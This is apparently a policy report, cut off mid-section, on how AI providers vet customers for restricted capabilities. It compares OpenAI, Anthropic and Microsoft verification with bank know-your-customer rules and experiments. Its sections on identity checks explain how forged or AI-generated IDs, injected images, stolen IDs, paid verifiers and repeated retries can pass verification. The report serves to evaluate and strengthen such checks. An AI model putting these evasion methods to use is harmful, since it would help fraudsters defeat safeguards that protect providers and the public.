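Anthropic had made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's security skills. On June 2 it wrote that it had no such safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. On June 9 it released Fable 5. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

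The reversal was limited, because Fable 5 blocks most security requests, including harmless ones, and passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic had separated the dangerous skill from the rest of the model, which let it release the rest to the public and reserve the skill for its partners. It still could not tell defenders from attackers by their requests. A provider that can restrict a single skill this way has much less reason to withhold a whole model.

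OpenAI did something similar in September when it released GPT-6 Astra broadly but limited advanced security work to hand-picked testers. That restriction lasted less than three months. By late November, organizations approved for the Red tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program could use Astra with reduced refusals, according to the program's help page.

Organizations in the Red tier need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newer security model, although all of them are eligible for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. Individuals can't apply for the Red tier, and buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee a place. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others.

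| Restricted release in 2026 | Who approves users | How organizations get in |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Invitation |
| GPT-5.6 preview, late June | OpenAI and the US government | Selection by OpenAI, then government approval |
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | Anthropic and the US government | Existing partnership, then government approval |
| Astra for advanced security work, early September | OpenAI | Selection as a tester |
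| GPT-6 Cyber, as of late November | OpenAI | Approval for the Red tier, then for the model |

Applications are gradually replacing invitations. Anthropic began merging Glasswing into its verification program in October, about six months after the launch, and by November it was offering a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to security teams and life scientists who apply and pass its vetting. A provider that takes applications has to check who the applicants are, whereas it can be fairly sure of the identities of a few dozen well-known companies it invites.

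## Checking who the customer is

OpenAI's organization verification has one part for the business and another for a person. Some products require both parts, while others, such as advertising, require only the business part. The rules described here are from OpenAI's help page as of November 17, 2026.

### OpenAI's organization verification

To verify a business with OpenAI, the applicant gives the organization's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and contact details, and accurate information about its activities or planned use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official business documents, and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the organization. It may compare the answers with business or tax registers, examine the documents, and run compliance or risk screening. It then approves the application, declines it,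 or asks for more information.

To verify their identity with OpenAI, a person photographs an original, physical government ID from a supported country and takes a selfie if asked. The ID must be current and show a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, screenshots, or digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses. It probably rejects digital IDs partly because a photo of a real license on a phone screen looks much like a photo of a forged one. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and anyone who attempts several verifications may lose access.

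OpenAI's process was simpler when it began in April 2025. Biometric Update reported then that it required a government ID, and that one ID could verify one organization every 90 days. Although the scheme was called Verified Organization, an ID shows who is behind an account and provides little information about the organization. OpenAI has since added the business checks and replaced the 90-day rule, now limiting each person to one account or organization.

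Under the old limit, one person could verify about four organizations a year. Someone whose organization lost its access might have returned under a new name after three months, unless OpenAI had also blocked the ID. The current page mentions no waiting period for verifying again, so returning this way now takes a second person's ID or a forged one. The new limit also affects honest people. A consultant who sets up accounts for several clients can verify only one of them, and the page doesn't explain what happens when someone who has verified one employer moves to another.

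### How Anthropic's checks compare

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* (version of November 6, 2026) describes similar requirements. Anthropic also rejects digital IDs. It always asks for a person's ID when it verifies an organization, whereas OpenAI sometimes verifies only the business. Persona, the company that screens new sign-ups for OpenAI, collects the ID and selfie. In April 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson described the checks as a response to a small number of cases of apparent fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). By November, users could also be asked to verify their identity when they tried to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine check.

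The two companies differ most in what happens after someone fails verification. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form to request a staff review. People rejected by its Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision. Users can retry or appeal only where the notice or the product offers that option. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported completing every step, seeing a message that verification had succeeded, and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. A single post can't show how common this is.

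### What each check establishes

A customer can pass one of these checks honestly and still mislead the provider about something else.

| Check | What passing it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | The ID is genuine and unaltered | Whether it belongs to the applicant |
| Face match and liveness check | A live person matches the portrait | Whether that person is acting for someone else |
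| Business-registry check | The firm legally exists | Whether the applicant may act for it |
| Proof of authority | The applicant may act for the firm | Who owns the firm |
| Screening of owners and directors | The named people are not on the lists searched | Whether other people really control the firm |
| Statement of intended use | What the firm claims it will do | Whether the claim is true |

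Companies can test an applicant's authority to act for an organization in different ways. OpenAI may request documents that show this authority. Anthropic accepts an organization's application to its security program only from an owner or administrator of the organization's account. Applicants who reach Claude through a cloud company must also run a command that shows they administer the cloud account. This is good evidence that the applicant controls the account, but the firm's management may not know about the application.

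Identifying a firm's owners requires a further search. Didit, which sells these checks, says in *Business Verification for AI API Access* that a registry lookup returns a firm's legal status, incorporation data and registered address. Didit then screens the firm, its owners and its directors separately against sanctions lists and other warnings. On their help pages, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks applicants to list the firm's owners, although the business documents may name them and OpenAI's risk screening may cover them. If the owners aren't checked, a shell company with genuine papers looks much like any other small firm.

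None of these checks can establish intent. OpenAI asks about intended use during business verification, but a register can't confirm the answer.

### How document and liveness checks work

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide a remote identity check into document validation, face recognition and the detection of fakes held up to the camera, which companies usually call liveness detection. A typical check runs as follows:

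1. The applicant photographs the ID, and software finds the card in the picture and reads it.
2. The software looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong font, a layout that departs from the official template, blurring around the portrait, or the faint patterns that appear when somebody photographs a screen.
3. It crops the portrait from the ID and compares it with the selfie. The result is a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to count as a match.
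4. It checks that the selfie shows a person and not a printed photo, a mask or a screen. Passive systems analyze an image that the applicant has already taken. Active systems ask the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head.
5. The system accepts the applicant, rejects them or passes the case to a human reviewer.

An attacker can hold a forged card or another person's photo up to the camera. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of identity document fraud, distinguishes this from an injection attack, in which the attacker feeds a manipulated image into the system without using the camera. Software can check a printed forgery for traces of the printer and the plastic, which an injected image doesn't have.

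Passports and some ID cards also contain a chip that can cryptographically prove it is genuine, so a forger can't fake the chip by copying the document's appearance. Das and colleagues note that reading the chip requires suitable equipment, that attackers can relay the signal from a genuine chip elsewhere, and that many remote checks can't use chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions chip reading on its help page.

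### Independent tests of error rates

The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry standard, defines the false acceptance rate as the share of fraudulent documents that are accepted and the false rejection rate as the share of genuine documents that are rejected. Operators can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise, so a single "accuracy" figure is of little use.

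The best recent evidence comes from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems. To test document checks, DHS used genuine IDs from Maryland and California, and fakes obtained through one of its own investigative laboratories. It set a minimum standard for each kind of error. The table combines results from two Biometric Update articles, *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

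| Type of system | Systems tested | Accepted enough genuine users or IDs | Stopped enough fakes | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

According to Microblink, the vendor that claims the best result, the standard for documents was to accept no more than 10% of fakes and reject no more than 10% of genuine IDs. Microblink reports that its system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine IDs. Another system rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The worst system rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted more than 10% of fakes.

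Matching a selfie to an ID worked better. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, and ten met all the minimum standards. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher for impostors who resembled the ID's real owner demographically, and that only seven systems kept this rate acceptably low. A careful impostor will choose a stolen passport whose owner is similar in age, sex and appearance.

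Different attackers have to get past different parts of the check. Someone who forges an ID can put their own photo on it, so they will pass the face match and the liveness check. Only the document check can stop them, and that was the weakest stage in the DHS tests. Someone who uses a stolen but genuine ID has to get past the face match and the liveness check. A person who is paid to verify an account with their own ID passes every stage, because nothing they show is false.

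Poor light can also cause honest applicants to be rejected. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on 634 paid volunteers in September 2024. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of real people, and the researchers passed any system that rejected no more than 3% on the worst of three phones. Seven systems passed in office light with staff guiding the volunteers, four passed when volunteers took their own selfies with an app, and only one passed in low light. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light on one phone. The researchers estimated that a typical system with a false rejection rate of 1.4% in good conditions would reject 2.8% of people who took their own selfies and 5.4% in low light. Applicants to OpenAI and Anthropic also photograph themselves, wherever they are, and Anthropic tells people who fail the check to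 try better lighting.

Remote identity checks may make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. An older study that Digital Government Hub summarizes found that two checks treated all groups alike and others did not, including one that wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often.

Errors also add up across the stages. The DHS standards allowed a document check to wrongly reject up to 10% of honest applicants and a liveness check up to 5%. At those rates, about one honest applicant in seven would fail on the first attempt, assuming the two errors are unrelated. Retries let many of these people pass, but they also help attackers. A forgery with an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each time would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Retries would not help a forgery with a flaw that the software caught every time.

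DHS withheld the names of the systems, although some successful vendors later identified themselves. Readers therefore can't tell from the results how well Persona's check works, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives error rates on its help page.

### Documents made with AI

Forged identity documents have become cheap. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground service that sold realistic fake passports and driver's licenses for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. If one in ten fakes passed a check, an attacker would spend an average of about $150 on documents to get one false identity accepted. If the check performed as well as Microblink says its own system does, that figure would rise to about $1,700. This might deter someone who wants to open hundreds of accounts, but it would hardly deter someone who needs only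 one for a serious attack.

Das and colleagues also ran their own test of nine publicly available models, some of them specialized forgery detectors and others general AI models such as GPT-5. They used AI to change the text and photos on 140 ID cards, printed the cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They gave the models these pictures along with 136 images of genuine IDs. At their normal settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When the researchers adjusted the settings so that only 1% of fakes passed, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

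None of the nine was a commercial identity check, and companies that sell those checks train their systems on large private collections of real IDs, so the figures can't be applied to Persona or its rivals. They do show that a provider couldn't safely replace a specialist check with a general model from 2025. Das and colleagues also cite a study of 20,448 Canadian IDs in which a new method found 276 cases of fraud. The detectors already in use had missed 222 of them.

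Other researchers think the danger is overstated. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that several open-source image models reproduced the layout and colors of an ID but not the fine detail of its material and texture. It concluded that these models pose a limited threat to checks that examine such detail. Das and colleagues found that in 200 attempts to change text on an ID, AI produced correct characters in 98% of English fields, but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones.

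The two papers are compatible, because an AI image straight from the model may fail a careful inspection, while a forger who starts with a real template, changes a few fields and prints the result has an easier job. Small edits are especially hard to find in injected images. In the DeepID challenge, a 2025 competition to detect digitally altered IDs, no team's system could reliably locate carefully blended changes to small text fields. A provider should therefore ask its identity company both how it protects the camera feed and how well it recognizes fake cards.

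### Why most rejected applicants are honest

If few applicants are malicious, even an accurate check rejects more honest people than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 3% of the honest ones would reject 90 malicious people and 2,997 honest ones.

It then rejects 90 malicious people and 2,997 honest people, so only about 3% of those it rejects are malicious. Ten malicious applicants pass. The check is still useful because it cuts the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,700. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

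| Invented case | Honest people rejected | Malicious people rejected | Malicious share of rejections | Malicious people admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2,997 | 90 | 3% | 10 |
| The check rejects 0.5% of honest people, not 3% | 500 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| 1,000 applicants are malicious, not 100 | 2,970 | 900 | 23% | 100 |
| Only 30 of the 100 malicious applicants use false documents | 2,997 | 29 | 1% | 71 |

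The last case is probably the most realistic of the four, because identity checks detect false identities and can't distinguish a malicious applicant with a genuine ID from an honest one. In that case the check catches 27 of the 30 people with false documents and, by accident, about two of the other 70. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product stops 90% of forgeries, even though 71 of the 100 malicious applicants get in.

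A failed check is therefore a reason to look again, but very weak evidence of wrongdoing. With the starting numbers, one reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 3,087 rejected applicants would need about 13 working weeks, a modest cost for a large AI company. A provider that allows no second look saves this money but leaves nearly 3,000 honest people rejected. If they try again from another account, the provider may also mistake them for people evading a ban, because the behavior looks much the same.

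### What an outside judge should ask to see

An auditor or regulator should ask for separate false acceptance and false rejection rates, measured by someone other than the vendor. The rates should cover the whole check, both on the first attempt and after retries, because each stage can have a low error rate while the whole check has a high one. They should also be broken down by country of issue, phone and demographic group. The false acceptance test should include AI-generated documents, both printed and injected.

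Appeal outcomes reveal mistakes that laboratory tests miss. If 1,000 rejected people appeal and the provider reverses 600 decisions, at least 600 rejections were probably wrong, and likely more, since many people give up without appealing. Few appeals are weak evidence of accuracy if applicants can't easily appeal or don't learn why they failed. Anthropic can open a person's records on Persona's platform to review an appeal, so it should be able to produce these figures.

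The judge should also ask what share of the accounts the provider later banned had passed verification, and compare it with the share of all accounts that had passed. If 40% of banned accounts were verified but 80% of all accounts were, a verified account was only one-sixth as likely to be banned as an unverified one. This comparison can mislead when a provider verifies mainly the accounts that already look suspicious, as Anthropic's spokesperson described in April, because the verified group then starts out riskier than the rest.

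When the provider bans a verified account, it should record whether the user had forged an identity, borrowed someone else's or used their own. Forged identities point to a weak document check, and borrowed ones to a weak face match or to people who sell their verification. If most offenders used their own names, a better identity check would have stopped few of them, and the provider would do better to spend the money on vetting what applicants plan to do and monitoring how they use their access.

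## What bank rules show about identity checks

Banks found the limits of identity checks long before AI companies did. Their know-your-customer (KYC) rules cover who owns a company and how customers use their accounts, in addition to customers' identities. Researchers have tested how well these rules work.

### The bank procedure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standards against money laundering. Governments write these standards into national law and punish banks that break it. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes fines of several billion dollars and notes that the FATF can blacklist a country where too many firms ignore the rules.

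A bank first identifies the customer, using a passport for a person or registration papers for a company. For a company, it must also find the beneficial owners, the people who really control it. The main obstacle is the shell company, which does no real business but can hold a bank account. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a cargo plane that Thai forces seized in Bangkok in 2009 with 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that had hired the plane had one director, a 28-year-old who had worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that sets up companies paid her $15 for each document she signed. Her passport was presumably genuine, but checking it would not have led anyone to the arms dealers.

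The third task is to judge how the customer will use the account, including where the money comes from, how much will pass through, and how risky the business is. Riskier customers should face more questions, which regulators call the risk-based approach. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities.

A British case shows what can happen when a bank identifies a customer and forecasts its activity but fails to monitor the account properly. In December 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million over its dealings with Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which prosecuted the bank, NatWest had expected the dealer to turn over £15 million a year. Over about five years the dealer deposited £365 million, including about £264 million in cash. Employees who handled the cash reported their suspicions,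 but the bank's investigators did not act on them properly. The bank's monitoring software also recorded some of the cash as check deposits, which it treated as less risky.

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States over a larger failure. The Justice Department said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

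### An experiment with invented customers

*Global Shell Games* reports the best-known test of whether firms follow the identity rules. Three political scientists and their assistants posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. The firms set up companies for clients, and each email asked for a confidential one. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

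In the placebo version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption. In another, he came from a corrupt country and worked in government procurement, an obvious place to collect bribes. In a third, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Islamic charities. In others, he mentioned the FATF's rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

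Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that 48% of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a photo ID. That figure includes the 22% that asked for no identification at all. The table shows how firms outside the United States responded to four versions of the email, as a share of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted uncertified ID | Wanted no ID |
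|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Corruption | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Terrorism | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| Extra payment | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

Fewer firms replied to emails with the corruption signal. The share that offered a company without any ID stayed the same, but the share that wanted certified ID fell. Findley and colleagues suspect that the law-abiding firms dropped out and the careless ones remained. A corrupt official would have needed about 11 emails on average to find a firm that asked for no ID, the same as the harmless consultant. The terrorism signal raised that number to about 18, which would be only a minor obstacle for a terrorist.

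Telling firms about the FATF's rules had no significant effect, and mentioning legal penalties didn't help either. But in the United States, claiming that the tax authority enforced the rules cut the share of emails that drew an offer without ID from 11% to 8%. This modest improvement suggests that firms respond more to an enforcer they know than to a standard they have heard of. Few American firms had been following the standard, and only nine of 1,722 asked for proper identification.

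Firms in tax havens were much better at checking customers' identities than firms in rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 haven firms to get an untraceable company, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments had spent years pressing the havens to reform while giving less attention to their own firms.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 and found no improvement (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022). Firms offered a company without ID in reply to 10% of emails, up from 8.7% a decade earlier, and asked for certified ID in reply to 5.6%, down from 9.7%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

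Several governments created public registers of company owners, but they let owners declare themselves without proof. One entry in the British register named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI provider that looks up a customer in such a register therefore gets unverified information.

### The same test on banks

Banks have compliance departments and much more to lose than company-formation firms, which are often small and in some countries unregulated. For a second study, the researchers legally set up a dozen shell companies in places with different reputations, then asked roughly 5,000 banks for accounts, approaching each bank three times. They varied the company's stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks would overlook risk for a more valuable customer.

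*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and that higher revenue made no difference either. Before publishing any results, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy what to expect, and the scholars predicted that banks would be highly sensitive to risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) adds that about a third of the replies asking for documents did not specify proof of the real owner, so papers from any representative would apparently have been enough.

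The researchers think routine explains this, because large organizations write standard replies to standard requests and their employees send them to whoever is asking. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, had complained in 2019 that banks' preventive measures too often became "a tick-box process". Greed doesn't explain the result, because greedy banks would have favored the richer companies.

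The study shows that banks' first response barely depends on risk, but it doesn't show that criminals get accounts. A bank that replies to a first email might still ask harder questions before opening an account. Roughly three quarters of the banks ignored a harmless test message, so the findings on what banks ask for come from a minority of them.

### How much criminal money the system catches

The most quoted estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, combined earlier studies and concluded that criminals had about $1.6 trillion to launder in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. According to US State Department data, authorities seized about $3.1 billion in money-laundering cases, or 0.2% of that total. By comparison, they seized more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates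 and more than 40% of its cocaine.

Both numbers are rough. Laundered money plausibly amounted to between 2.1% and 4% of world output, which would put the share seized between 0.13% and 0.25%. The seizures came from 38 of the 62 countries examined, and more than 80% of the money came from North America, so the data probably missed a good deal of money seized elsewhere. Even so, seizures would have to be five times as large to reach 1% of laundered money.

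Later European estimates are higher. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) collected figures from national asset recovery offices and extrapolated them to the whole EU. Only 15 offices could report how much their courts had finally confiscated. Agence Europe describes a more recent report that compares seizures with the revenues of nine criminal markets.

| Estimate | Criminal money per year | Amount caught per year | Share |
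|---|---|---|---|
| World, about 2009 (UNODC) | $1.6 trillion | $3.1 billion seized | 0.2% |
| EU, 2010–14 (Europol) | €110 billion | €2.4 billion seized or frozen | 2.2% |
| EU, 2010–14 (Europol) | €110 billion | €1.2 billion confiscated | 1.1% |
| EU, later report | €92–188 billion | About €4.1 billion seized (implied) | 2.2–4.4% |

Europe may not be ten times better than the world as a whole at seizing criminal money. Europol took its €110 billion figure from a study of illicit markets, which put their revenue at 0.9% of the EU's output. The UNODC put all criminal proceeds at 3.6% of world output. If crime earned that much in Europe, the same seizures would be about 0.5% of criminal proceeds. The choice of what to count as criminal money therefore changes the estimated share seized fourfold, regardless of how well banks perform.

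These rates are also a poor measure of KYC alone. They depend on police, prosecutors and courts as well as banks, and they leave out deterrence. If a bank turns a launderer away, nobody seizes anything, so the refusal doesn't appear in the figures. Seizure rates can show that most criminal money stays with criminals, but not how much worse laundering would be without the checks.

The cost of compliance is only slightly easier to estimate. LexisNexis Risk Solutions put it at $206.1 billion a year worldwide in a 2023 survey. The company sells compliance products, so it benefits from a high estimate, and the figure covers all work against financial crime, not only identity checks. Even so, the estimate is more than 60 times the amount the UNODC counted as seized. The two figures come from different years, and a fair comparison would also count the crimes banks prevent, but the system would need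 to prevent a great deal of crime to justify that cost.

### Dropping whole classes of customers

High costs also change whom banks will serve. Suppose a small charity working in Syria earns its bank $500 a year, while checking its partners and payments costs $2,000. The bank loses $1,500 a year on the charity even if every payment is honest. It can avoid that loss by closing the account, and save more by refusing all such charities without examining any of them. This practice is called de-risking.

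Correspondent banks make international payments on behalf of other banks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that their number fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Compliance costs were one of several causes, and another was that banks were cutting unprofitable business after the financial crisis. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that about two thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

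The same behavior appeared on a small scale in the experiment on banks, where more banks refused or failed to reply when a company's profile suggested terrorist financing. ICIJ reports that banks seemed to prefer accepting or rejecting a customer outright to investigating. This is the opposite of the risk-based approach, in which a warning sign should lead to more questions. Investigating costs money and leaves the bank responsible for its conclusion, so a bank that expects to be punished for accepting a criminal, but not for refusing an honest charity, will tend to refuse.

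### What carries over to AI

Unlike banks, AI providers generally have no legal duty to identify customers before unlocking a model, so a provider that checks carelessly usually breaks only its own policy. It is in a similar position to the company-formation firms that knew the FATF's rules but had no regulator watching them, which is a reason to doubt that published standards alone will produce careful checks. A provider does have one motive that those firms lacked, because misuse of its model can embarrass it publicly or lead the government to intervene, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

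Banks also report suspicious activity to a national authority, which can link a strange payment at one bank to a payment at another. AI providers have no general equivalent. If one provider bans a customer for suspicious work, the customer can apply to another provider that may not know about the ban.

Monitoring requests to a model also differs from monitoring payments. A payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, so software can compare a gold dealer's deposits with its forecast. Requests to a model have no common unit, and a thousand harmless ones may matter less than a single dangerous one. But a provider that keeps records can read what the customer asked for, while a bank that receives a £50,000 deposit has to infer its purpose.

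AI companies have an advantage in screening applicants because there are fewer of them than firms that sell shell companies. Someone who wants an untraceable shell company can try thousands of firms, so if each wrongly accepts 10% of such customers, at least one will almost certainly say yes. If only five providers sold a dangerous AI capability and each wrongly admitted 10% of malicious applicants, someone who tried all five would have about a 41% chance of getting in, assuming the errors were independent. AI companies lose this advantage once an open-weight model offers the same capability.

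Despite these differences, the arms case and the bank study both suggest that checking a representative's ID is a poor substitute for finding out who controls the company. AI providers that verify organizations could ask for the owners' names and, for the most sensitive access, proof of ownership. They could also record a customer's planned use in enough detail to notice departures from it. For example, a reviewer who knew that a customer planned on "testing our own payment software, about 20 hours a week" could recognize an attack on somebody else's network as a departure, but "security research" would be too vague for this.

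The experiments may be the most useful part of the bank research to borrow. A provider or an outside auditor could submit applications that differ only in risk and see whether reviewers ask the riskier applicants more questions. Testers wouldn't have to lie, since the bank study used legally registered companies and described their business truthfully. If risky and harmless applicants got the same questions, the reviewers would be following a routine regardless of risk, as the banks did. If the risky applicants got no answer, the provider would have started de-risking, which means avoiding risky customers instead of assessing them.

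A provider could also estimate the misuse it misses more accurately than anyone has estimated undetected money laundering. The UNODC had to guess how much criminal money existed. A provider that stores its customers' activity could have experts examine a random sample of approved accounts, including ones that had never been flagged. If they found misuse in 5 of 1,000 accounts, that would suggest about 50 in 10,000, with a wide margin of error, and the provider could compare that estimate with the number it had caught.

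## Registering approved uses: Microsoft's Limited Access

Microsoft restricts who can use some of the AI services on Azure, its cloud platform, and what they can use them for. A customer picks a use from a list, and Microsoft's approval covers only that use. Microsoft introduced this policy, called Limited Access, on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023, to get approval or lose the features.

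The policy began mainly with face recognition. Software that detects faces, blur or glasses in a picture stayed open to everyone, but customers now needed approval to use software that identifies whose face it is. Microsoft withdrew general-purpose tools that were supposed to infer people's emotions, gender or age, partly because experts don't agree on what "emotions" are. Most customers could no longer get these capabilities for any declared purpose, though Microsoft kept them for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

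### Which services need approval

Microsoft (2022) listed five restricted services in July of that year. It later added custom avatars (synthetic video presenters) and OpenAI's language models. The table starts from an April 2026 copy of Microsoft's list and adds any later information from Microsoft.

| Service | What needs approval | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Verifying or identifying a person | Restricted in June 2026 |
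| Vision | Recognizing celebrities in images | Restricted in April 2026 |
| Video Indexer | Recognizing celebrities and identifying faces in videos | Restricted in March 2026, but missing from the April list |
| Custom Neural Voice | Professional features for building a synthetic voice | Restricted in May 2026 |
| Custom avatar | All features | Restricted in May 2026 |
| Speaker Recognition | All features | On the April 2026 list, despite a retirement date of September 30, 2025 |
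| Azure OpenAI | Turning off content filters or changing abuse monitoring | Restricted in June 2026 |

A customer can't rely on the list alone. Microsoft's instructions for Video Indexer still required approval the month before the service disappeared from the list. Speaker Recognition, which identifies people by voice, has the opposite problem. In *Speaker Recognition API returns "Unauthorized"*, Gouri (2025) described trying to use it ten weeks after its retirement date and getting an error that called it a "gated service". Another user on Microsoft's forum told him to apply for approval. Software that screens harmful content offline isn't on the list, but Microsoft required registration for it in July 2025.

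### How an application works

A customer applies for each service separately:

1. The customer fills in a registration form using an email address from its organization. Microsoft denies applications from personal addresses.
2. It selects its intended use from the form. If the use isn't there, the customer can suggest it to Microsoft but can't get approval for it.
3. Microsoft checks whether the applicant is a "managed customer", meaning one that works directly with a Microsoft account team.
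4. Microsoft reviews the application, usually within 5 to 10 business days. For face recognition, Microsoft reserves the decision to its "sole discretion".
5. If it approves, it unlocks the features in the customer's Azure subscription. If it refuses, the customer can address the reasons and apply again.
6. Microsoft may later ask the customer to confirm the information again.

The choice of use matters most for face recognition, which has two main forms. Verification, such as a selfie check, compares two images to see whether they show the same person. Identification compares one image with many stored faces to find out who the person is. As of June 2026, Microsoft had approved six uses for businesses, including verifying people before giving them access to a service, opening doors without a card, and finding faces in film archives. It had approved eight for governments and international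 organizations, including finding missing persons and responding to life-threatening emergencies.

One approved government use is helping to prosecute or defend a suspect. The suspect must already be in custody and can't be a minor, and the country must have a fair and independent judiciary. The custody requirement rules out searching a crowd for a suspect. Microsoft has to judge for itself which countries' courts are fair.

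US police departments can't use Azure's face recognition for any purpose, and other customers can't use it on their behalf. Microsoft announced on June 11, 2020 that it would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. Anyone who sets up the Face service must attest in the Azure portal that they will follow this rule. Microsoft's wording refers to police departments and to state and local police, but does not mention federal agencies. A separate rule bars police worldwide from using real-time face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to look for suspects in uncontrolled settings.

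### A small firm without an account manager

In *I need to complete the Facial Recognition Limited Access Review*, Castillo (2023) asked on Microsoft's forum about a typical commercial use. His company sold online software that records when employees arrive and leave, and it wanted to switch from Amazon's face recognition service to Azure. But according to the application form, Microsoft would deny anyone who wasn't a managed customer.

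His plan would fit the June 2026 list of uses if the software verified workers. An employee might enter a staff number, and the software would then compare a new photo with the stored one. Microsoft gives "verifying a worker" as an example. If the software instead recognized each employee who walked up to the clock, it would be using identification. The closest approved use would then be access control at a door, which a time clock may not provide.

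Microsoft advises against using the service where people feel pressure to enroll, as many employees would if their boss asked, so employers would need to offer an alternative, such as a PIN. The firm also couldn't sell the face recognition feature to a US police department, even for officers to clock in, because Microsoft bans use by US police departments for any purpose.

None of this helps a firm that has no account team. A Microsoft employee told Castillo that unmanaged customers could still submit the form and that the company would contact them about "any opportunities to join an eligibility program". In April 2026 Microsoft was still making the same offer, but it also told customers that it couldn't accept requests to become managed, which a firm must be to get approved.

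Linares (2025), in *Access to Azure Face API denied*, wrote on behalf of a Microsoft reseller whose customer had completed the form and proved that it controlled its internet domain. Microsoft closed the case, refusing the customer because it was unmanaged. Linares asked whether a more expensive subscription would help, or whether the company building the software could apply instead.

Restricting the service to managed customers limits how many applications Microsoft has to examine closely, and an account team may already know what a customer does. But having an account manager is a poor measure of risk. Two firms could sell identical attendance software, and only the one with an account manager would qualify. In Castillo's case, a refusal wouldn't have kept face recognition out of the product, since he was already buying it from Amazon.

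### From registering models to registering exceptions

Microsoft initially applied the same approach to OpenAI's language models. When it opened the Azure OpenAI service to businesses in January 2023, developers had to apply and describe their intended use, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023). An early version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to attest to every use they planned and to submit another form to add more.

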